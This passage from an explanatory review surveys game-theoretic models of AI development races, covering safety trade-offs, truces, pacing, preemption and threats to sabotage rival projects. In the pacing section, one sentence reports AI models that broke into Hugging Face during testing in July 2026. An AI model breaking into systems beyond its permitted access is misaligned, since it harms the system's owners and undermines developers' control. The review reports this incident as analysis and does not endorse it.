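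The missile example only partly fits the theory. By 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered the mistake, and disclosure alone did not stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

The history of the atomic bomb shows why the amount of safety competitors give up might change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Spending soared, and the project went ahead with its first test although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. On this reading, the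 last stage of a race is the most dangerous because extra effort then has a predictable effect on who wins.

### When does a laggard gamble?

A state that is behind may give up, wait until it catches up, or risk deploying technology it barely understands. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models this decision over many rounds. Two states each start with some level of technical knowledge and may learn more in each round. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

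The laggard gambles on its cruder technology if it would hate to lose and the technology has a good chance of winning. In one example, the best version a lagging state can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. If the state catches up with the leader, it can use an equally effective version with a 1 percent chance, so catching up reduces the shared risk. But if enmity is moderate, or the cruder technology is unlikely to work, the laggard prefers to wait. In that case, catching up raises the shared risk, because the laggard poses no danger until it does.

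A wide gap between competitors may therefore not always make a race safer. A laggard with a poor but real chance of winning may be more dangerous than an equal competitor. The safest laggard is so far behind that it couldn't win even by taking risks with safety. Stafford and colleagues assume that states know each other's position. A laggard that wrongly believed its technology was good enough to win could take those risks even when the true gap was hopeless.

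Making the technology safer can also raise the overall chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.3 and a disaster risk of more than 20 percent for each full deployment, neither state uses its most powerful version in the safest equilibrium. If research cuts that risk to 16 percent, both states deploy fully whenever they can, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements to those versions reduce the overall risk.

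### More competitors, more speed

Adding a firm to a race changes how the others behave, but the effect depends on the resources it brings. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that newcomers divide a fixed pool of resources instead of adding to it. In their model, firms in a crowded market shift from safety to speed, which makes the eventual AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe.

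They also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains by achieving AGI. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where a team's worst outcome is a disaster valued at 0. Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore make a market with many firms safer and one with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that restricting resources is not always the answer, and that a few well-supported firms might have room for both safety and new capability.

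Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies go too fast. He considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time, but delays the profits and may let a rival win the market. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly risks, by at least

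Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If one rule sets the pace for all companies, the required reduction is only r. With three companies and Gan's values of 0.25 percent for r, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π, a racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

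| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

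These figures show how the incentives interact under assumed levels of danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would race at exactly that speed. In his calculation, removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest afterward eliminates only 39 percent of the original difference. The two problems make each other worse, so neither percentage by itself measures the contest's importance.

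Gan adds competitors without reducing each company's computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the companies. Both find that more companies mean more danger. Gan's table assumes that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, companies may each do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five companies.

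The companies in Gan's model also speed up in response to safety measures. When all three must spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent, so the faster race cancels only part of the benefit.

The number of competitors is partly a result of the race. In what economists call an all-pay contest, losers also bear their costs. Suppose winning is worth 100 units and each attempt costs 30, win or lose. Three equally matched teams can each expect a profit of about 3. A fourth would reduce each team's expected winnings to 25, less than the cost, so it stays out. If costs differ, the least efficient teams stay out first. Very expensive technologies may therefore attract only a few strong competitors. However, if each loser could still sell its work for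 10 units, the fourth team would expect 32.5 and enter. In the 2013 model, with µ = 1, maximum enmity and no information, a fourth team would raise the risk from 67 to 75 percent.

Competition can also make firms deploy too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. If every firm waits for another to go first, fewer enter than would maximise their joint profits. A race to the bottom occurs instead when going first brings a large enough advantage, and becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

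### Why would competitors accept such a bad outcome?

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very little safety, because all of them would have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

In the 2013 model, teams could gain by drawing lots and letting the winner work alone with complete safety instead of racing. When five teams with maximum enmity and µ = 1 race in ignorance, each has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.04. The lottery would raise it to 0.20. For two teams, it would raise the payoff from 0.25 to 0.50. The proportional gain is larger when the race is more dangerous.

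The teams would also have to abide by the draw. With two teams, the loser gets 0 by staying out. If it secretly re-entered with a safety level of 0.82 while the other team took full precautions, it would win two times in three and could expect 0.54. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides gain from a promise that one of them will later have reason to break. A team that knows it is far ahead may not agree to a fair draw. With public capabilities, maximum enmity and a lead of 0.8, it expects 0.8 from racing and only 0.5 from a coin toss. Ord's argument is therefore strongest when somebody can enforce the result and the rivals are either close or do not know who is ahead. An agreement to publish safety research requires less of the teams, since none of them has to give up the prize.

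### One winner, one decision and a price for safety

The pressure to cut corners comes from a large prize that only one competitor can win. If customers could easily switch to a later and better product, arriving first would matter less. In Gan's main calculation, a company a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. In Gan's analysis, if every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so some of the contest would remain.

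The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause one too. When enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each state chooses 45 percent less safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. This is because part of its caution now makes a rival's victory safer, which it values very little.

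Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety only once, so no team can reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one. The companies in Gan's model also fix their research shares at the start. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every date, and under some conditions both pause.

Finally, a unit of safety costs exactly one unit of performance in the 2013 model. Some precautions cost less than that, and a test that finds a serious fault early may even save time. Let a unit of safety cost p units of performance instead. The equilibrium in ignorance then becomes

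s = µ/(pen),

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams take full precautions if p is 0.5, but the risk of disaster is 75 percent if p is 2. For five teams to take full precautions, p would have to fall to 0.2.

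## When will rivals stop before disaster strikes?

Threatening to race forever if a rival breaks a truce deters the rival only if it cares enough about later profits. Suppose two firms play the same prisoner's dilemma every year. A firm earns 4 units if both hold back (R), 3 if both race (P), 8 if it races alone (T) and 0 if it holds back alone (S). Both firms use a strategy called grim trigger, in which each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Breaking the truce earns a firm 4 extra units once, then costs it 1 unit in every later year.

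The discount factor δ is what a unit of profit next year is worth today. Keeping the truce for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). A firm therefore keeps the truce if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold here is 0.8. If δ is 0.9, keeping the truce is worth 40 and breaking it is worth 35. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, racing from the first year is also an equilibrium, so repeated play makes a truce possible but does not guarantee one.

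The threat of retaliation deters firms less when retaliation may never come. Suppose a firm that breaks the truce has a chance v of a decisive victory, after which it earns 8 units a year forever. Breaking the truce is then worth 35 + 45v, and the truce fails once v exceeds 11 percent. The risk of extinction also weakens the threat. If a third party has a 15 percent chance each year of destroying everyone, the discount factor δ falls from 0.9 to 0.765, and both firms prefer to take the larger profit now. A known final year is worse still, because nobody can retaliate after it. Both firms will race in that year, so they have nothing to lose by racing in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

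When the firms themselves could cause the disaster, however, a firm that races puts its own future profits at risk, which can be enough to make it stop.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, calculated how far two firms would develop a dangerous technology before stopping. Both firms advance at the same constant speed, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for ever can strike at a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time given that it has not struck yet. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

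Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. Let m be the proportional increase in its profit from one more unit of technology, which economists call marginal log profit. A short further step of length dt raises all its future profits by a proportion m·dt, and brings a chance λ·dt of losing them all. The firm should stop as soon as

m ≤ λ.

The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

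If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither races past the date when m falls to λ. A firm that stops on that date knows that its rival will notice and, once it is racing alone, will want to stop too. Both would be worse off if they kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium, provided that each firm knows the other is rational.

For example, let a firm's profit be proportional to (1 + its own technology)^0.5 divided by (1 + its rival's technology)^0.3. This profit function is separable, meaning that the rival's technology does not affect the proportional gain from a further step. That gain is 0.5/(1 + t) after t years. With a constant hazard of 0.05 a year, the firms stop when

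0.5/(1 + t) = 0.05, or t = 9.

In this separable case, the rivals stop after exactly nine years in every equilibrium, unless disaster comes first. The chance of disaster before then is 1 − e^(−0.45), or about 36 percent.

Both firms would have preferred to stop sooner. When they advance together, each one's progress reduces the other's profit, so the proportional gain is only 0.2/(1 + t), which falls to 0.05 after three years. A binding pact to stop then would cut the risk to 14 percent. If the hazard halves to 0.025, the firms keep going for 19 years and the total risk rises slightly, to 38 percent, an example of risk compensation.

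Rivals stop later when competition is fiercer. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop at t = 1.0 under their formula, with a 22 percent risk of disaster. If a lead of one unit gives a firm 73 percent of the market, they may continue until t = 3.5, which raises the risk to 78 percent.

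### When a stop is hard to see

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster the firm might cause. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, but neither firm can reach one by stopping alone.

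Fudenberg and Koh work out the critical delay for firms whose profits grow at a rate α with their own progress and shrink at a rate β with their rival's. Let r be the discount rate. Endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

They use α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a hazard rate of λ = 1. If time is measured in years, the critical delay is 15 years. It is this long because the danger is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Stopping together is worth ten times a firm's current annual profit, while endless racing is worth only 1.2 times that profit. If the hazard rate is 0.55 instead, the critical delay falls to six years.

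In this example, with any shorter delay, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, but not necessarily promptly. Each firm has a reason to hold out, because the firm that stops second gains ground until it notices that its rival has stopped. This advantage shrinks as detection speeds up, while the harm to both from racing on stays large. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is therefore at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

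### How much trust does a stop require?

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, whatever it learns. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With the same figures as before (including the hazard of 1) and an average detection delay of two years, trust under their formulas is low below about 9 percent, medium between about 9 and 17 percent, and high above about 17 percent.

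When trust, the probability that a rival is rational, is low, every equilibrium ends in ruin, because a firm that stops will probably do so alone. With medium trust, two rational firms can stop together at the outset, but they may also race for ever in equilibrium, since neither would stop first. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems unlikely to do so. The chance that two rational firms race for ever is then at most (k/o)², where o is the odds that a rival is rational and k, here 0.21, is those odds at the boundary between medium and high trust. This limit is about 4 percent at 50 percent trust and below 0.1 percent at 90 percent trust.

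These limits apply only when both firms are rational. If each has an even chance of being crazy, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is, and disaster then follows whatever the other does. The trust needed to stop is low only because the hazard is so high. With a hazard of 0.55 instead of 1, the medium zone disappears, and ruin is certain unless trust exceeds 44 percent.

Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose trust is 8.3 percent and the hazard is 1 again. Two rational firms could agree to stop on a set date, or one could stop first and wait for the other to notice. The table gives the value of each plan as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit. The columns for stopping on the date and waiting for proof assume a rational rival stops on the date. The other two columns assume a rational rival races until it sees the firm stop.

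| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes two and a half years to arrive, a firm that waits for it may race on long after the rival has stopped, so a rational firm stops on the date. If proof takes one year, the wait is short enough that each firm wants the other to stop and prove it first. Neither stops on the date, and stopping first still leaves a firm worse off than never stopping, so ruin is certain. If proof takes six months, a rational rival follows quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

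At this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that the agreed stop fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years. Going first is worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months. Even with instant detection, the limit on the chance of ruin between rational firms would be 30 percent, so better monitoring cannot fully replace trust.

### Firms that can pause and resume

The nine-year limit also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a finished technology remained as dangerous as it was on the day they stopped, stopping would prevent only further increases in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would then stop when m ≤ λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows with technology. In the nine-year example the hazard is constant, so λ′ is 0 and the firms would never stop, however high the hazard, because they would face it either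 way.

The same two economists study lasting danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026 as several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Firms in the model can change speed at any time, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, even during a pause. In this model, pacing means starting on the threshold and advancing at speed g, which carries no risk.

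Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy with a pacing strategy, each of which depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. They summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk. The rates α and β again describe how a firm's own progress and its rival's affect its profit, with α greater than β. The example in the table uses α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and g = 0.5.

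| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 2% to 5% a year | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is worth more than joint pacing only if this extra growth exceeds the hazard, which explains the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a leader whose rival will always race. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader slows down, so endless racing by both firms is not an equilibrium.

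Suppose the hazard is a constant 3 percent whenever a firm is above the threshold, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Joint pacing is then worth 33 times current annual profit to each firm, and joint racing is worth 25 times. If one firm always races while the other always paces, the racing firm gets 100 times current annual profit and the pacing firm gets 11 times.

Pacing therefore depends on how the rival responds to a firm that speeds up. If the rival starts racing as soon as it sees the change and never slows down again, the firm that sped up gets 25 instead of 100 and would have done better to pace. With full observation, this strategy, called a grim trigger, supports pacing in the example because joint pacing gives each firm at least as much as joint racing. Racing is also an equilibrium, since a firm that slows down alone falls from 25 to 11, so the firms can keep racing even when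 both would like to stop.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that speeds up can then build a lead before anyone responds. By the paper's formula, pacing is possible with a lag of up to 11.8 years at a 3 percent hazard, but only up to 2.2 years at a 2.2 percent hazard. Above the upper cutoff of 5 percent, pacing is possible with any lag. Pacing together can be more profitable than racing and still not be stable. At the 2.2 percent hazard, joint pacing is worth 33 and joint racing 31, but pacing is not an equilibrium if the lag is three years.

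Those lags are long because the example assumes slow growth. If every rate were ten times higher, with g unchanged, the limits would be 14 months and just under three months. A firm could prolong its rivals' trust by revealing internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator. The calculation also assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless until deployment. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, so secrecy may be more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

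Two tied firms can get so far ahead of safety that they do better to race on than to wait for it to catch up. At the 3 percent hazard, they will wait only if their lead over safety is less than about 3.2 years of full-speed development. At that distance, the wait would last 6.4 years, with no growth and the hazard still present. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard cutoffs drop to 0.8 percent and 2 percent, and at a 3 percent hazard only pacing remains an equilibrium.

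Firms that cooperate may not choose the safest course for everyone else. In the same example, with g back at 0.5, both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Their payoffs include the profit they would lose in a disaster but not the harm to the public.

### Why does haste win in some models?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In this model, first posted in December 2025, the prospect of a shared disaster does nothing to hold rivals back, however bad the disaster would be. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share S. Otherwise, a disaster costs each player D. Their payoffs are

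Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The shared disaster term cancels, so leading is better than following whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)p).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 8 and a disaster costs each player 1,000 (D). Leading is better than following if the AI is worth more than 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 260. Tan calls the range from 10 to 260 the "suicide region". At a value of 100, the leader expects to lose 128 and the follower 200, so each player prefers to lead. If D rises to 10,000, the upper end of the region moves to 2,510 while the lower end stays at 10.

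The calculation leaves out the case in which both players wait. Suppose each would then get 0, and let u be the chance that the rival deploys if this player waits. If the loss from disaster is 100, the expected loss is 200u from waiting and 128 from deploying, so a player should deploy only if u is above 64 percent. If the loss from disaster is 10,000, u has to be above 96 percent. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint easier to justify when the rival might also wait.

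Tan argues that the AGI race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. On that assumption, Tan's result is correct and agrees with *Racing to Ruin*. In that paper, a firm that is certain its rival will never stop gets 1.18 times its current annual profit by racing and 0.74 times by stopping. Racing is better for that firm however high the hazard, since stopping would not make it any safer. The two papers differ because *Racing to Ruin* allows for a rival that stops when it sees the other firm stop. In its example, a modest chance of this is enough to make stopping the better choice, although the example assumes an extreme danger.

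Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation also restrains its enemy. Tan gives waiting a payoff of 0 in that case, so a worse disaster does make a first strike less attractive. With the numbers above, the value needed to justify acting first would be 260 instead of 10.

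Waiting could also make the technology safer. In Tan's model, the AI is more likely to be safe the longer safety research continues, but the model compares leader and follower at a single date, so it leaves out the safety either player would gain by waiting longer. Under the model's learning formula, doubling the research time would raise an 80 percent chance of safety to 96 percent. The first player to deploy an AI worth 100 would then expect to gain 48 instead of losing 128, before discounting for the delay.

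Rivals may also race because each thinks it is more careful than the other. If a player puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, and would lose 1,000 units in a disaster, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 100 units. That exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so it would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing. A worse potential disaster would give the player more reason to hurry. This reasoning, too, depends on the rival deploying if the player waits. If the rival would also wait, the player could avoid the 20 percent risk from its own AI by waiting.

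Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both players are far from deployment. Near the end, however, a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm instead learns that a rival has stopped, and a rational firm then stops too. It also keeps its existing profits after stopping, whereas in a winner-take-all race the player who comes second gets nothing even if the AI is safe.

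## When does a coming breakthrough tempt a rival to attack or sabotage?

The firms and states in these models can race or stop, but they cannot make a rival stop. Real states can try to stop a rival by hacking its computers, cutting off its power or bombing its laboratories. They are most tempted to do so when they expect the rival to become much stronger soon.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

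War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A state that is gaining strength may be willing to promise not to exploit its future power in order to avoid an attack today. But once it is stronger, nobody can make it keep its word, and its rival knows this in advance.

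In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. Each year they divide something worth 1 unit, such as influence over a region. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. B attacks this year if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p₁ is A's chance of winning a war this year.
- p₂ is A's chance of winning a war in any later year.
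- c is what a war would cost B.
- δ is the discount factor, or what a unit next year is worth today.

The left side is the expected growth in A's power, discounted for the delay. The right side is small because B gains little by avoiding a war now. If B waits, A will exploit its reluctance to fight by demanding more, so B will still lose much of what it would have lost in a war.

Suppose that the two states are equally strong this year, so p₁ is 0.5, and that δ is 0.9. Everything at stake, now and in all later years, is then worth 10 units.

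| A's later chance of winning (p₂) | Cost of war to B (c) | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ)² | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.55 | 1 | −0.005 | 0.01 | No |

In the first row, war is worth 4 units to B, which is 5 minus the cost of 1. Peace is worth only 1 unit, because even if A gives B everything this year, A will take everything afterwards. Both states would prefer an equal split every year, worth 5 units to each, to war, but B has no reason to believe that A would stick to it. In the last row, A's rise is so small that a generous share this year makes up for B's later losses.

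The formula doesn't apply to the second row, because it assumes that A's later demand, p₂ + c(1 − δ), is no more than the whole unit, and at a cost of 40 the demand would be 4.9 units. Comparing the payoffs directly still shows that B would not attack, since it would get −35 from war and 1 from peace. But it also shows that B stops attacking once war costs it 4 units, rather than the 31 given by the formula.

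If A and B start out equally strong, then, no shift in power is large enough to make B start a war that would do it harm worth more than 40 percent of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that. But in the model, the worst that can happen to B in peace is losing the disputed prize. A government that expected its rival's AI to destroy it would have more to lose by waiting. An attack may also do B much less harm than a war would. If B could stop A's rise with a cyberattack and lose 1 unit by doing so, it would be tempted again, so the model gives more reason to expect sabotage than invasion.

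This can happen even if neither state misjudges the other or wants conquest. B may fight without expecting A to attack it later, because the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger are reason enough. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany and Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

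A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. With the numbers above and a war cost of 1, B tolerates a rise in A's chance of winning to about 57 percent. European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. Sharing an AI breakthrough might have a similar effect if the rival could use it quickly.

### Why speed matters

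*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that several kinds of war share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose that A's chance of winning climbs from 50 to 90 percent by five points a year instead of all at once, and that B still loses 1 unit by going to war. B never attacks, because each year A can compensate B for the next small loss of power, leaving it 85 percent of the unit in the first year and 50 percent in the eighth. If a breakthrough moved the odds by 40 points within a year, A could not give B enough that year to make up for what B would lose.

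First-strike advantages can have the same effect, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Powell's condition implies that patient states cannot keep the peace when attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. The problem can also arise when states bargain over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. Advanced AI chips may be another example, because a country that gets more of them can build stronger AI and then make larger demands.

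### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

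Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and gains the power to dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to interfere, first by secretly degrading the AI's training and, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They cite two precedents for preventive thinking, Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence of the temptation to attack than of what states usually do.

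The firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop because each expects the other to stop too, whereas under MAIM a state holds back because it expects a rival to wreck its project. This requires four conditions:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues favour espionage and more transparency about data centres.
- The project remains vulnerable to attack.
- Each side knows which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate.
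- Sabotage does not grow into a war. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people an attack might kill.

These conditions must all hold at once. Suppose a project costs 3 units and a decisive lead would be worth 10. A state will start the project unless its rivals have more than a 70 percent chance of stopping it. To stop it, they must detect it, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the overall chance is 73 percent, which is barely enough. If one step drops to 80 percent, the chance of stopping the project falls to 65 percent and the state goes ahead.

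The rivals must also be better off carrying out the threat. Suppose a rival would lose 10 units if the project succeeded, 1 unit by attempting sabotage, and 40 units in a war. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the rival gains from it only if the chance of starting a war is below 20 percent. If it feared a loss of 18 units from the project instead of 10, for example because it worried that the AI might escape control, it would accept a chance of up to 38 percent. Greater fear of disaster could persuade a state to pause its own project in the earlier models, and here it also makes the state more willing to attack a rival's project.

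*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" as one possible future for AI and suggests it may be the default. The threat alone might lead states to police themselves, which would keep AI capabilities low without an international agreement. The paper notes that countries have often sabotaged rival military projects, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable this future would be.

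### Can the threat hold?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop AI permanently. Algorithms and chips can improve without large data centres in known places. As they improve, and as developers learn to spread training over many sites, a state could eventually pass today's frontier without building an obvious target. They still take the threat of sabotage seriously as a temporary measure, because it might delay the most advanced systems long enough for safety research and institutions to improve.

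Security may also improve. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a missile strike on a nuclear power is much more likely to start a war. If the rival had begun to hide its work, the attacker might also guess wrong about where the most advanced system was and hit the wrong target.

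Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, raises a different difficulty in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government that wanted to reassure its rivals by keeping its AI industry vulnerable would have to do so deliberately, whereas nuclear powers are vulnerable to one another mainly because missile defence is so hard. This would be physically and politically difficult in the United States, where the AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

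The aims conflict over where to put data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But Mueller points out that a state can discourage attacks by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attacker would then expect harsher retaliation. Remote sites make sabotage safer, which strengthens MAIM but also makes an unnecessary attack more tempting.

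Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind. A state that expects to lose the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI programme to cripple the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something its rival values more, but the rival may not believe the threat, and carrying it out could start a larger war. Even a credible threat might not stop a saboteur that thought it could remain unidentified.

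Mueller notes that a rival can safely approach a precise red line, whereas a vague threat may keep the rival further away. AI capabilities also change quickly, so a limit that made sense one year could be useless the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such threats work only if both sides believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous or would bring dominance. A government that thought AI was ordinary commercial software would not expect anyone to risk war over it.

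*Superintelligence Strategy* already addresses part of this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM only potentially stable and say it could need careful maintenance. They treat setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects as open-ended problems with no purely technical solution. Their proposals for transparency and agreed steps of escalation would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The proposals would help less if projects became more secure or training spread to smaller sites, since a state with something to hide could refuse to be transparent.

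In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage distinguishes a sudden preventive strike from a coalition's threat to use force against states that break agreed safety standards. Under the coalition's approach, a state would know in advance what could provoke an attack, and others could try trade penalties or cut off its chip supply before using force. This approach depends on negotiated verification, which MAIM was meant to work without.

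### Would an AI lead shift power fast enough?

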